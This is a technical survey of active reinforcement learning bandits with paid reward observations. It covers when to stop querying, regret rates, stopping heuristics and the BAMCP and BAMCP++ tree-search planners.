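Statisticians reached a similar result decades earlier for the "one-armed bandit", in which the agent knows the average reward of one arm and not the other. The agent sees every reward without paying, but pulling the known arm teaches it nothing, so that pull corresponds to an unqueried round. In *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, Berry and Fristedt (1979) let the weight of each round vary and prove that if the sequence of weights is "regular", an agent that pulls the known arm should keep pulling it from then on. Their theorem generalises work from 1956 by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, who gave equal weight to a fixed number of rounds, and by Bellman,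 who used a constant discount factor.

For each round, r is the total weight of all later rounds divided by the total weight of that round and all later rounds. The sequence is regular if r never rises from one round to the next. With ten equally weighted rounds, r is 9/10, then 8/9, then 7/8, and so on. With a constant discount factor δ, r is always δ.

This condition also rules out waiting in the safe-arm example with a query cost. A query there is worth 0.25r − c(1 − r) per unit of remaining weight. If r never rises, neither does this value, and the remaining weight shrinks every round. So a query that isn't worth making now won't be worth making later, and one that is worth making now loses value if the agent waits.

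An irregular sequence of weights can make it better to wait. Suppose the first round has a weight of 1 and each of the next ten has a weight of 0.1. The ratio rises from 0.5 in the first round to 0.9 in the second. With c = 0.5, a query in the first round has a net value of 0.25 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.25, while a query in the second has a net value of 0.25 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.175. This is another case of a falling query cost, since the second round's weight is one-tenth of the first's.

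An agent that doesn't know when its task will end can also do better by waiting to query. Suppose it is running a pilot project with a 90% chance of ending after the second round and a 10% chance of continuing to round 100. The expected number of rounds after the first is 10.8, so with c = 2, a query in the first round is worth 0.25 × 10.8 − 2 = 0.7. If the agent waits, it learns without querying whether the project will continue, and it can query in the third round only if it does. That plan is worth 0.1 × (0.25 × 97 − 2), or about 2.2, so the agent should wait.

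Berry and Fristedt's theorem concerns a single unknown arm and free observations, so it doesn't directly apply to ARL with several unknown arms. The two arguments above cover that case when the horizon is known or the discount factor is constant.

### How the querying phase can vary

The result doesn't specify how long the querying phase lasts, which can depend on the answers. In the example with the known arm at 0.7, an agent on the two-query plan stops after a failure and queries again after a success, so two agents with the same prior in the same bandit can stop at different times.

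An agent can also decide in advance how long to query before stopping, but it may do much worse. Schur and colleagues tested such a method, Fixed-N, which Tucker and colleagues had developed for arms with equal query costs. In simulations with up to 100 arms, it performed poorly compared with two methods in which the answers determine when to stop querying, even when every query cost the same. Schur and colleagues suggest that its fixed exploration period was too long in many of the bandits, though they didn't test this explanation separately. They had also altered Fixed-N to handle arms with related rewards, so the comparison isn't a test of the original method.

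The agent also doesn't have to query all arms equally often. When Schulze and Evans describe the best behaviour in a bandit as querying every action up to some point, they mean that the agent queries whichever arm it pulls until then. In the example with the known arm, the agent has no reason to query that arm, because it already knows the average. Schulze and Evans also mention a case where rewards have a variance of 1 for one action and 1,000 for another, so a Bayes-optimal agent would have to query some actions many more times than others. If queries cost more for one arm than for another, the agent has a further reason to divide them unevenly.

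### Explore-then-commit with free feedback

In ordinary bandits, an explore-then-commit method tries out the arms for a while and then pulls only the apparent winner. It resembles the best schedule in ARL, but it is not the best choice when feedback is free. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) prove in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that, for two arms whose rewards follow a bell curve, such strategies are "necessarily suboptimal", even if the data determine when exploration ends and even if the agent knows the size of the difference between the arms.

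In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees the reward of every pull without paying, so if it commits to one arm, it ignores later rewards that could reveal it chose the wrong one. In ARL, the agent sees later rewards only if it pays for them, so an agent that stops querying and commits ignores no information.

The two results are consistent even if c is zero. Schur and colleagues' proof covers that case, and query-then-stop policies include those that query in all T rounds, as every ordinary bandit method does when feedback is free. Garivier and colleagues show that it is a mistake to stop learning early in that case.

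The querying phase in ARL also differs from an exploration phase, because the agent can pull the arm that looks best and collect a good reward while it learns. How much it should do this depends on the query cost c. Krueger and colleagues point out that when c is zero, the problem is an ordinary bandit, and the agent has to balance learning against collecting reward in every round. When c is much larger than the differences between the arms, the reward lost by querying a worse arm hardly matters, so the agent should use its few queries to find the best arm as efficiently as possible.

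Statisticians call this task best-arm identification. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) reports that Degenne and colleagues showed in 2019 that an explore-then-commit method can't reach the lowest possible regret in an ordinary bandit, where feedback is free, if it explores with an optimal identification method. The paper also describes a 2021 model by Yekkehkhany and colleagues in which the agent pays for each exploration step and minimises a weighted sum of these payments and its regret. As in ARL, this gives the agent a direct reason to stop exploring.

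## How many queries to make before stopping

Since the agent should query first and then stop, it only has to decide in each round whether another query is worth making. If it stops, it keeps pulling the arm that looks best until the rounds run out. If it queries an arm, it faces the same decision again with new beliefs and one fewer round.

Let W(b, n) be the highest total return, minus query costs, that an agent with beliefs b can expect from n rounds. Then

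W(b, n) = max { n · m(b), max over arms a of [ μ_a(b) − c + E W(b′, n − 1) ] },

with W(b, 0) = 0. Here μ_a(b) is the agent's estimate for arm a, m(b) is the highest of its estimates, and b′ is what it believes after seeing the answer. If an arm gives a success or a failure, E W(b′, n − 1) is the average of the values after each, weighted by μ_a(b) and 1 − μ_a(b). The agent starts with no rounds left and works backwards. The formula needs no option for pulling an arm without a query now and querying later, because such a plan is never better than the two that remain.

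With two success-or-failure arms, four numbers describe the agent's beliefs: the successes and failures it has seen from each arm. Over 40 rounds there are 135,751 possible combinations, which a computer can easily work through. With ten arms and the same 40 rounds, there are more than 4 × 10^15. This growth, n^(2K) for n rounds and K arms, led Krueger and colleagues to rule out the exact calculation in practice.

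### A small case worked exactly

Suppose that both arms have a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and c = 0.5. An agent that queries one arm and then commits expects 0 in the first round. As before, a success raises that arm's estimate to 0.75 and a failure sends the agent to the other arm, so it expects 0.625 in each of the other T − 1 rounds. Its advantage over never querying is

0.625(T − 1) − 0.5T = 0.125(T − 5).

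The two plans tie at T = 5, and the plan with the query has the higher total from T = 6 onward. At T = 15 its total is 8.75, compared with 7.5 for the other plan.

At T = 15 the agent should stop after that one query. Suppose it saw a success, so that the arms stand at 0.75 and 0.5. If it queries the same arm again and sees a failure, the estimate drops to 0.5, which only makes the arms level. A second query is therefore useful only if it leads to a third. It costs 0.5, and it has a 1/4 chance of showing a failure, after which a query of the other arm is worth 0.125(T − 3) − 0.5. The total is

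−0.5 + 0.25 × [0.125(T − 3) − 0.5],

which is positive only from T = 24. After a failure in the first round, a second query needs an even longer horizon.

### A rough formula for long horizons

With thousands of rounds, a simple approximation shows how the number of queries grows. Suppose the agent makes N queries and then commits. The error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so it can't reliably separate two arms whose averages differ by less than about 1/√N. If it picks the worse of two such arms, it loses about 1/√N per round, or T/√N in total. Ignoring constants, the agent should choose N to minimise

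cN + T/√N.

One more query adds c to the first term and takes about T/(2N^(3/2)) off the second. These are equal when

N = (T/2c)^(2/3).

For T = 10,000 this gives about 184 queries if c = 2 and about 22 if c = 50. If the horizon becomes eight times as long, N becomes four times as large, so the agent queries in a smaller share of its rounds. If the price becomes eight times as high, N falls to a quarter.

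The Fixed-N method of Tucker and colleagues uses this formula with one constant added. It takes an ordinary bandit method whose regret over N rounds is at most C√N, runs it with queries for the first

N = (CT/2c)^(2/3)

rounds, and then lets it carry on without them. The method must not do worse per round after the queries end than it did before, which holds for optimism and Thompson sampling.

The constant C greatly increases the number of queries. For the optimistic method in the experiments, C is 8√(K log(KT/δ)), where δ is the probability that the method's error margins fail. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and c = 1, C is more than 35 for any δ. The formula gives about 290 queries without C, while Fixed-N, which includes C, makes more than 3,100.

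### What a prior does to the number

The rough formula assumes the arms are as hard to tell apart as possible. A Bayesian agent instead averages over the bandits it considers likely, which can result in far fewer queries.

Take two success-or-failure arms with uniform Beta(1,1) priors, and an agent that queries each arm k times before committing to the better-looking one. Under a uniform prior, every number of successes from 0 to k is equally likely, so an arm's estimate is equally likely to be 1/(k + 2), 2/(k + 2) and so on up to (k + 1)/(k + 2). The higher of the two estimates averages (4k + 3)/(6(k + 1)). An agent that knew the better arm would expect 2/3, so the difference is

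1/(6(k + 1)) per later round.

While it queries, the agent loses an average of 1/6 per round in reward, plus c. With 10,000 rounds and c = 2, the best such plan queries each arm 19 times, for a total of 38. With c = 50, it queries each arm three times, for a total of 6. The rough formula gave 184 and 22. That comparison is loose because the formula ignores constants, but if the horizon becomes a hundred times as long, the uniform-prior agent makes about ten times as many queries, while the formula gives more than twenty times as many.

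A uniform prior makes near-ties rare. The chance that two arms lie within 1/√N of each other is about 1/√N, and confusing two such arms loses at most 1/√N per round, so the expected loss per round after N queries is about 1/N. Minimising the total query cost plus expected loss, cN + T/N, gives N = √(T/c). The number would be different under a prior that made close arms likely, or one that already put each arm's value in a narrow range.

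### Why no method avoids the T^(2/3) rate

The rough formula gives a total loss of about 1.9 × c^(1/3)T^(2/3) at its best N. Tucker and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than c^(1/3)T^(2/3), so no method can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement.

Their proof uses arms that behave like coins. All are fair except one, which succeeds with probability (1 + ε)/2, and the agent doesn't know which one it is. It takes on the order of 1/ε² queries to detect such a small bias, which costs about c/ε². If the agent doesn't find the coin, it loses ε/2 in nearly every round, or on the order of Tε in total. The worst choice of ε makes these two losses equal:

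ε = (c/T)^(1/3).

Either way, the agent then loses on the order of c^(1/3)T^(2/3). With c = 1 and T = 10,000, ε is about 0.046, so the good coin succeeds about 52.3% of the time. If the bias were larger, the agent would need fewer queries to find the good coin, and if it were smaller, the agent would lose less by choosing the wrong one.

Worst-case regret grows more slowly in an ordinary bandit, as √T rather than the T^(2/3) of ARL. With T = 1,000,000, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. In both settings, the agent needs about 1/ε² observations to separate two arms that differ by ε. In an ordinary bandit, each observation loses at most ε, so the total loss is about 1/ε. In ARL, each observation costs c however close the arms are.

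Krueger and colleagues connect this to partial monitoring, a general theory of learning when feedback may not include the reward. In this theory, problems with two possible outcomes fall into four classes by how the worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, T. Regret is zero in "trivial" problems, and it grows as √T in "easy" ones, T^(2/3) in "hard" ones, and T in "hopeless" ones. Ordinary bandits are easy, and bandits with a query cost are hard.

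Regret also depends on the number of arms, K. Tucker and colleagues' guarantee for their main method that adapts to the answers grows in proportion to K. Schur and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows with the cube root of the sum of all the arms' query costs, and give a method that matches it up to logarithmic factors. If every query costs c, the sum is cK, so apart from those factors, eight times as many arms need only double the regret.

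The rate also holds under some changes to the problem. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) credits Seldin and colleagues with a 2014 lower bound for rewards that an adversary chooses. The paper extends the bound to problems where each round comes with one of d descriptions, such as a type of user. If the types have nothing in common, each is a separate bandit with about T/d rounds. Adding the lower bounds for the d bandits gives one of order (cKd)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

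### Clear winners and ties

In the worst case, the difference ε between the arms shrinks as T grows, but in a real bandit it is fixed. With enough rounds, a fixed difference becomes easy to detect, and an agent that stops querying once the better arm is clear can do much better than T^(2/3). The chance of picking the wrong arm falls exponentially with the number of queries, so about log T queries are enough to keep the expected loss small.

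Schur and colleagues give the exact form of this result for independent arms whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Δ is the difference between a worse arm's average reward and the best arm's. In the long run, regret must grow at least as fast as 2σ² log T times a sum with one term per arm. Each worse arm contributes (Δ + c)/Δ², and the best arm contributes c/Δ², using the smallest Δ among the worse arms. This lower bound applies to every method whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every bandit. One of their methods comes within logarithmic factors of the bound when T is large enough, and the required T grows as 1/Δ³.

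With two arms, σ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, each tenfold increase in the horizon eventually adds at least 5 units of regret if the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.6, and at least 127 if they differ by 0.1. In the worst case, the same increase multiplies the regret by 4.6.

*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* counts queries separately from lost reward. It proves that about log T queries are enough if one arm is best, but that any method that does well in every bandit must make more if two arms tie for best. After log T queries, a tie looks the same as a tiny difference, so a method that stopped there would also stop too early in some bandit where one arm is slightly better. Ties don't cause this problem in ordinary bandits, because an agent that keeps pulling two equally good arms loses no reward.

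An ARL agent pays for every query and gains nothing by finding out whether two arms are tied, since either arm will do, so it needs a way to stop without finding a winner. Otherwise it could query tied arms for all T rounds, at a cost of cT. According to the same paper, even a tiny fixed query cost makes regret grow in proportion to T if the agent keeps making unnecessary queries.

The paper's algorithm, BuFALU, uses confidence limits, a lower and an upper value that very likely have an arm's true average between them. It compares the arm with the highest lower limit to its strongest rival and queries whichever has the wider range. It stops querying when the rival's upper limit falls below the leader's lower limit, or when the possible improvement falls below a tolerance ε(t), which the designer sets for each round t. BuFALU isn't given the horizon, so its limits widen slowly over the rounds,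 and it may start querying again after a pause. The query-then-stop result doesn't cover this case.

### The price of a changed mind

Krueger and colleagues wanted a stopping rule that was quick to compute and didn't have the flaw of looking only one query ahead. Their mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH) estimates how many queries in a row the agent would need before the second-best arm caught up with the best. It calls this number m̂ and continues to query only if

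c · m̂ < α × (expected regret from committing now).

The regret on the right is the agent's estimate under its beliefs, summed over the remaining rounds, and the designer chooses α. While the condition holds, a standard bandit method picks the arm to query. Once the condition no longer holds, the agent commits to the arm that looks best.

For an arm that the agent has queried n_i times and whose estimate is Δ̂ below the leader's, m̂ is 2((n_i + 1)Δ̂)², rounded up. If several arms trail the leader, m̂ is the smallest of their values. The square makes sense if the answers move the estimates like a random walk, which typically needs about d² steps to cover a distance d.

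For example, suppose the rival has had 9 queries and is 0.2 behind. Then m̂ = 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8. If the agent expects to lose 200 by committing now and α = 1, it continues at c = 2, because 8 queries would cost 16, which is less than 200. At c = 50 they would cost 400, so it stops. If the rival were still 0.2 behind after 49 queries, m̂ would be 200, and the queries would cost 400 even at c = 2. The expected regret would also be much lower because the evidence would be stronger, so the agent would commit.

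If two arms are equal, their estimates will differ by about 1/√N by chance after N queries, which makes m̂ about N. The left side of the rule is then about cN and the right side about T/√N. MCCH therefore tends to stop after about as many queries as the rough formula gives, although the rule doesn't use that formula. It can stop earlier if one arm takes a temporary lead by chance.

They tested MCCH on success-or-failure arms over 10,000 rounds, with c = 2 and c = 50. They compared it with three other rules:

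- The knowledge gradient estimates the value of several queries in a row by treating beliefs and rewards as bell curves.
- Another rule queries in round t with probability 1/t. Whatever the price, that makes about 10 queries on average over 10,000 rounds, nearly half of them after round 100.
- The last stops when the underlying bandit method selects only one arm.

MCCH "never quite beats" the others at either value of c, but its performance varies less between the two. The last two rules don't depend on c, which is why they sometimes do badly.

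A further test compared MCCH with an agent that stops at a time fixed in advance, using c = 2 and six arms with average rewards of 0.7, 0.5, and 0.4 for the other four. MCCH had slightly lower average regret and was much less sensitive to the choice of α than the other agent was to its stopping time. This helps in practice because the best fixed time depends on how far apart the arms' averages are, which the agent doesn't know when it starts.

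### Stopping when no rival could repay the cost

MCCH has no regret guarantee. Tucker and colleagues developed two adaptive rules that use confidence limits and proved a T^(2/3) regret guarantee for one of them, Worth-it-Width.

Separating two arms that differ by Δ takes at most about 8 log(T)/Δ² queries, ignoring some terms inside the logarithm. Picking the wrong arm costs at most TΔ. If Δ is small enough, the queries cost more than the mistake. Setting the two equal gives a width

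w = (8c log(2KT/δ)/T)^(1/3).

The agent treats the arm with the highest lower limit as the leader, and stops when no other arm's upper limit exceeds the leader's lower limit by more than w. Until then, it compares the leader with the arm that has the largest possible advantage over it, and queries whichever of the two it has queried less. The agent stops even if the arms are equal, because the gap between their limits eventually shrinks to w or less.

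The rule is cautious because the limits must hold in every round with high probability. With two arms, T = 10,000, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, w is about 0.22. If the arms are equal, the agent queries each roughly 2,200 times before it stops, so it queries in more than 40% of the rounds.

Their other rule, Delta Max Regret, asks how much one more query would lower an upper bound on future regret. With t rounds gone and a bound Φ on the regret per round, the agent queries if

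c ≤ (T − t) × (Φ now − Φ after one more query).

This rule looks only one query ahead, but it doesn't get stuck the way a one-query EVSI does, because the bound shrinks a little with every observation. If Φ is C/√N, the rule reduces to Fixed-N. *Early Stopping in Contextual Bandits and Inferences* (2025) takes a similar approach for batches of users, weighing an upper bound on regret against rising sampling costs. One version also requires the bound to first fall below a set threshold.

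Tucker and colleagues compared these rules on two arms with success chances of 0.5 ± Δ/2, a query cost of 1, and horizons of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, running each setting 20 times. They left out tree search, which Schulze and Evans had run on bandits of at most 40 rounds. Fixed-N performed about the same whatever the difference between the arms, because it makes the same number of queries in easy and hard bandits. Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width throughout, and much better when the arms had similar success chances.

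Whether MCCH or Delta Max Regret did better depended on the horizon and on how much the arms differed. MCCH commits earlier and picks the wrong arm much more often. When the arms are close and the horizon is short, this does little harm and saves queries. When the arms differ more or the horizon is longer, a wrong commitment loses more reward, and Delta Max Regret did better.

Removing parts of Worth-it-Width showed which ones mattered. Without the width w, the agent had to query until it found a winner. It did about as well as before when the arms were far apart and substantially worse when they were close. An even simpler version used ordinary optimism to choose which arm to query and did no better than an agent that queries in every round. An optimistic agent rarely picks the worse arm after a while, so that arm's upper limit stayed too high to rule it out.

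All these rules require T. When T is unknown, Tucker and colleagues start with a guess and double it each time the agent runs past it, keeping all the old data. An agent that had stopped querying may then start again, because more queries are worthwhile when more time remains. On records of which news articles Yahoo's readers clicked, doubling the guess did not harm any of the methods they tested, although the agent in that problem also sees details of each user and article.

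### Stopping rules when prices differ

Schur and colleagues use similar confidence limits, but let the query cost vary between arms. They also assume that similar arms have similar rewards, so querying one arm narrows the limits for arms like it.

Their method C3-GP first queries the arms it is least certain about, for at most T^(4/7) rounds, which is 77 rounds when T = 2,000. It then scores each rival based on how much better than the leader it could be, and lowers the score of rivals that are expensive to query or might be very poor. When no score reaches a threshold, it stops and commits to the leader. Their other method, GP-C-LUCB, is simpler and stops when the strongest rival's upper limit is within a fixed distance of the leader's lower limit. The threshold and this distance both shrink roughly as T^(−1/3), the same rate as w.

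These are the two methods that did better than Fixed-N in simulations, where the standard setting had 50 arms, 2,000 rounds and 30 runs. Both also had lower regret than Worth-it-Width at every horizon Schur and colleagues tried, up to 4,000 rounds, with equal and with unequal prices. Worth-it-Width fell behind quickly as the number of arms grew, because it learns about each arm separately. When Schur and colleagues raised the price of a few arms that had cheap neighbours, C3-GP's regret barely changed, while the other methods' regret rose.

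Schur and colleagues also built a bandit from the records of a power plant. They grouped operating conditions into 16 arms, used the plant's electrical output as the reward, and set random query prices between 1 and 5. Both new methods again did better than the older ones, and C3-GP did best. But the comparison favours the new methods, because they ran the older ones as if every query cost as much as the most expensive one. A higher assumed price makes Fixed-N stop querying sooner and Worth-it-Width accept more uncertainty, even when most queries are cheap.

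## Tree-search planners that approximate the best schedule

The exact recursion in the last section gives the best schedule, but the number of beliefs it must evaluate grows too fast for more than a few arms. A planner can estimate the same values by simulating a sample of possible futures, even when actions move the agent between states. Schulze and Evans found that an existing planner of this kind almost never queried in a small bandit, and they changed it to make it query more often.

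### Beliefs as part of the state

Adding the agent's beliefs to its state, as described earlier, produces a model called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. Each of its states is a pair ⟨s, b⟩, where s is the agent's ordinary state and b is what it currently believes. If the agent takes action a, it moves to ⟨s′, b′⟩ with probability

P⁺(⟨s, b⟩, a, ⟨s′, b′⟩) = E_b[P(s, a, s′)].

The right side is the chance of moving from s to s′, averaged over all the environments the agent considers possible, and b′ is the agent's belief after it sees the move and updates b by Bayes' rule. The agent can calculate this average from b without knowing the true chances. The new model therefore has no unknown parts, and the best plan in it is the Bayes-optimal policy for the original problem. A bandit has only one ordinary state, so the pair reduces to b, and the recursion for W(b, n) solves the bandit's Bayes-adaptive MDP.

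Most work on Bayes-adaptive MDPs assumes the agent knows the rewards and is uncertain only about where its actions lead. In ARL the rewards are unknown too, and the agent sees them only when it pays. Schulze and Evans handle this by treating a pull with a query and a pull without one as separate actions, and by adding a "null reward", written ⊥, which the agent observes when it doesn't query. Seeing ⊥ doesn't change the agent's beliefs about rewards, but the planner still counts the pull's expected reward.

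With two success-or-failure arms, a round can turn out in six ways, because a queried pull of either arm can show a success or a failure, and an unqueried pull of either arm shows nothing. Over 40 rounds this makes about 10³¹ possible histories. The exact recursion needs only the 135,751 sets of beliefs counted in the last section, because it merges histories with the same counts of successes and failures. A search tree normally stores these histories separately, so it can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

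### How BAMCP searches

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures and growing a tree of the promising ones. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) applied it to Bayes-adaptive MDPs in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Before each real action, their algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), repeats the following steps as often as time allows.

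1. Sample a model. BAMCP draws one complete environment from the agent's current beliefs and uses it for the whole simulation. In a two-armed bandit this means drawing a success chance for each arm, for example 0.9 and 0.3.
2. Select. It starts at the agent's present position and moves down the tree. At each node it takes the action with the highest value of Q + u√(log N / N_a), where Q is the average return that the action has had in earlier simulations, N is the number of visits to the node, N_a is the number of times BAMCP has tried the action there, and u is a constant that the designer chooses.
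3. Expand. When the simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, BAMCP adds one new node.
4. Roll out. It plays the remaining rounds with a fast rule called the rollout policy, and adds no more nodes.
5. Back up. It adds the total return to the averages of all the nodes that the simulation passed through.

When the time is up, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the top of the tree. It then updates its beliefs with what it actually observes and plans again from the new position.

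The second term in the selection rule makes BAMCP return to actions it has rarely tried. With u = 1 and 1,000 visits to a node, an action with 10 tries gets a bonus of 0.83 and one with 500 tries gets 0.12. Most simulations therefore go to the action that looks best so far.

Drawing a single model per simulation is much faster than updating the agent's beliefs after every simulated observation when the prior is complicated. Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP still reaches every node with the same probability as the slower method. This works because models that make an observation more probable reach that observation's branch more often. If BAMCP draws many success chances from Beta(0.5, 0.5) and simulates a query with each one, the draws average 0.5. High draws produce a success more often, so the draws that reach the "success" branch average 0.75, which is the mean the agent would have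 calculated with Bayes' rule.

They also prove that, if u is large enough, BAMCP's estimate at the top of the tree converges to the Bayes-optimal value, up to a small numerical tolerance, as the number of simulations grows. They checked this in bandits with free feedback, where Gittins indices give the exact answer. Convergence was slow when two options were almost equally good. In one case, with a discount factor of 0.95, the agent chose between a certain 0.5 per round and an uncertain arm with a Beta(17, 19) belief. Trying the uncertain arm immediately was worth 10.088, and postponing it for one round was worth 10.084.

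The rollout policy matters a lot when there are few simulations. Guez and colleagues used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience, and trained it on the agent's real observations so far. The rollouts took the action with the highest learned value half the time and a random action otherwise. With this policy, BAMCP had the highest score in all four standard test problems. In a maze with 264 states, it collected an average reward of 965, while the best competitor collected 818.

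### Why BAMCP hardly ever queries

Schulze and Evans made three changes to BAMCP to use it for ARL. The sampled model includes rewards as well as transitions. In the tree, a queried action costs c and branches on the observed reward, while an unqueried action doesn't branch on the reward but still adds it to the return. The rollout policy never queries, because the agent doesn't learn within a rollout and a query would only lower the return.

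The guarantee still holds, so BAMCP would find the Bayes-optimal schedule with unlimited simulations. But with 200,000 simulations per decision, it almost never queried in a 30-round bandit.

The trouble comes from the rollouts, which can ignore the answer to a query. With 15 rounds, two arms with Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors and c = 0.5, an agent that queries once and then pulls the better-looking arm expects a total of 8.75, and an agent that never queries expects 7.5, as the last section showed. If the simulated agent queries once and then picks arms at random for the other 14 rounds, it expects 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the first round and 0.5 in each of the others, or 7 in total. This is lower than the return from never querying by exactly the cost of the query, because the simulated agent didn't use the answer.

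Querying beats never querying only if the simulated agent picks the better-looking arm in more than 64% of the later rounds. This threshold is 68% with 12 rounds and 90% with 6. As Schulze and Evans point out, most simulated futures that begin with a query are bad ones, though their claim that querying is optimal only if the agent plays flawlessly afterwards is strictly true only at the very shortest horizons.

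They describe the result as a vicious circle. The rollout policy learns only from real queries, and the agent makes a real query only if simulated queries lead to higher returns. That happens only if the simulated agent goes on to use the answers, which an untrained rollout policy doesn't do. Even if one simulated arm had given a reward on all ten pulls, the rollout would be just as likely to pull the other one. So the agent doesn't query, and the rollout policy stays untrained.

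The tree could break the circle, because inside it BAMCP does choose actions according to past simulated results, but the tree is too shallow. With six outcomes per round, 200,000 nodes spread evenly would cover between six and seven rounds. In practice, the part of the tree below the query stays small, because the query looks worse by about c after the first few simulations and the selection rule sends most later simulations elsewhere. Guez and colleagues warned in 2012 that this rule can be misled for a long time when the best plan lies in a part of the tree where returns are generally low.

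Random variation makes the problem worse. Under this prior, the total reward from 15 pulls of one arm has a standard deviation of about 5.5, because the arm may be very good or very bad, while the query's advantage over never querying is at most 1.25. A few unlucky simulations can therefore make BAMCP neglect the query, even when the simulated agent uses the answer.

### The two repairs in BAMCP++

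Schulze and Evans called their improved version BAMCP++. It changes how the search treats new nodes and how the rollouts choose actions.

The first repair, delayed tree expansion, reduces the random variation. BAMCP++ runs several rollouts from a new node and pools their results before the selection rule chooses between the actions there. Averaging 100 rollouts cuts the standard deviation to a tenth, for example from 5.5 to 0.55. This makes the search less likely to reject a query because of a few bad draws. Delayed expansion doesn't fix the other problem, because the average of many rollouts that don't use the answer is still too low.

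BAMCP++ introduced episodic rollouts, in which each simulation gets its own copy of the Q-learner. The copy starts with what the agent has learned from real queries and keeps learning from the queries made in that simulation. The rollout favors actions with higher learned values but sometimes takes others. If a simulated query shows a success on the first arm, for example, the copy raises its value for that arm, and the rollout then pulls it more often. BAMCP++ discards the copy when the simulation ends.

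The planner thus counts at least part of the benefit of a real query when it simulates one. Each rollout takes longer, so the agent can run fewer of them in the same time. Guez and colleagues had mentioned rollout policies that depend on the sampled model and noted this kind of overhead. Schulze and Evans compare their approach to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and also uses a fast learned policy to guide a slower search.

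The convergence guarantee survives both changes. The tree eventually covers every possible position, and from then on the rollouts no longer affect the estimates.

### The bandit tests

Schulze and Evans tested both planners on the bandit with arms at 0.2 and 0.8 and c = 0.5, starting from Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors. They varied the number of rounds up to 40 and gave this number to the planners, which ran 200,000 simulations before each action. For each number of rounds, they averaged the return over 100 repeats. They chose u, and the amount of delay in BAMCP++, by grid search.

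BAMCP++ came close to the best return for horizons above 15 rounds, while BAMCP did little better than picking arms at random. Schulze and Evans also recorded how often each agent queried in each round, with horizons of 30 and 50. The Bayes-optimal agent always queries in the first few rounds at both horizons. At 30 rounds, the exact recursion gives an agent that always queries twice, then stops if it has seen two successes from the same arm. BAMCP almost never queried at 30 rounds and did so only with low probability at 50. When it did query, it used the answers, so its problem was misjudging the value of a query beforehand.

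BAMCP++ failed at short horizons. With 12 rounds, it performed at about chance level, although the Bayes-optimal agent queries. With 15 rounds, after 100,000 simulations, it still estimated a higher value for not querying in the first round than for querying.

The two true values are very close there. If the agent queries at once, it expects 8.75. If it waits until the second round to query, it expects 0.5 + 8.125 = 8.625. The difference is 0.125, while the returns of single simulations have a standard deviation of about 5. Even if the simulated agent played perfectly from the second round on, it would take more than 10,000 simulations of each option to separate them by two standard errors. The simulated agent doesn't play perfectly, so the search needs many more.

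The agent loses 0.125 with one such mistake. The difference is just as small in the following rounds, so a planner that gets it wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. After ten postponements, the agent has five rounds left and a query is no longer worthwhile. It has then lost 1.25, the whole difference between querying at once and never querying. A planner can therefore end up far from the best schedule even though each of its estimates is nearly right.

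### How close to optimal the results are

Schulze and Evans compared the planners with an all-knowing policy that always pulls the better arm and never queries. For a fairer comparison, they also subtracted the cost of up to three queries from that policy's return. They acknowledge that the Bayes-optimal policy would be the ideal comparison but say it is hard to compute. It is hard in general, but not for two arms and 40 rounds, as the last section showed.

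The substitute is too generous for judging how good BAMCP++ is, because an all-knowing agent never pulls the wrong arm. A learner has to pull one arm before it knows anything, and the answers will sometimes mislead it. An agent could be told that the success chances are 0.2 and 0.8, but not which arm has which. With 40 rounds, its best plan is to pull and query the better-looking arm until the evidence favours one arm by two answers. A success counts as evidence for the arm pulled, and a failure as evidence for the other. No learner can do better on average over the two possible orders of the arms. The expected returns are as follows.

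| Policy | 15 rounds | 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Never query | 7.5 | 20 |
| Best learner that knows the two chances but not their order | 9.6 | 28.6 |
| All-knowing policy, minus three queries | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| All-knowing policy | 12 | 32 |

The Bayes-optimal agent with Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors gets 9.5 at 15 rounds if it picks the first arm at random. This is almost as much as the better-informed learner gets, but a full unit less than the all-knowing policy with three queries. Even a perfect planner would therefore fall below that policy's line, so the gap between BAMCP++ and the line includes both planning errors and losses that no planner could avoid. The averages are also noisy. With 40 rounds, an agent loses about 22 units when it occasionally commits to the wrong arm, and an average over 100 repeats has a standard error of about 0.6.

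A single bandit is also a weak test of a planner's average performance over the prior. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior favours success chances near 0 and 1, and arms at 0.2 and 0.8 are easy to tell apart. A better test would draw many bandits from the prior and compare each planner's average return with the exact value, which is 8.75 at 15 rounds. That would also show at which horizons BAMCP++ queries too little or too much.

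The tests show that BAMCP fails and that the two repairs together help a lot, since the difference between near-chance and near-optimal returns is much larger than the noise. They don't separate the effects of the two repairs or test whether querying early is right. Krueger and colleagues had already argued in 2016 that it is, and Schulze and Evans cite their result and use it to judge how well the planners approximate the best schedule.

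### The same failure without a query cost

To find out whether paying to see rewards was to blame, Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP on the Double-Loop, an older problem in ordinary reinforcement learning where the agent sees everything without paying. The agent starts where two loops of equal length meet and must complete a loop to collect its reward. It knows the rewards but not where its actions lead. The best policy is to keep going round the left loop.

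In the original tests by Guez and colleagues, where each loop had length 4, BAMCP scored 387.6 over 1,000 steps, slightly more than any competitor. Schulze and Evans lengthened the loops to as much as 10 and kept the settings at 10,000 simulations and u = 3. BAMCP's performance dropped quickly beyond length 4, and it eventually did no better than a simple Q-learner that doesn't plan ahead.

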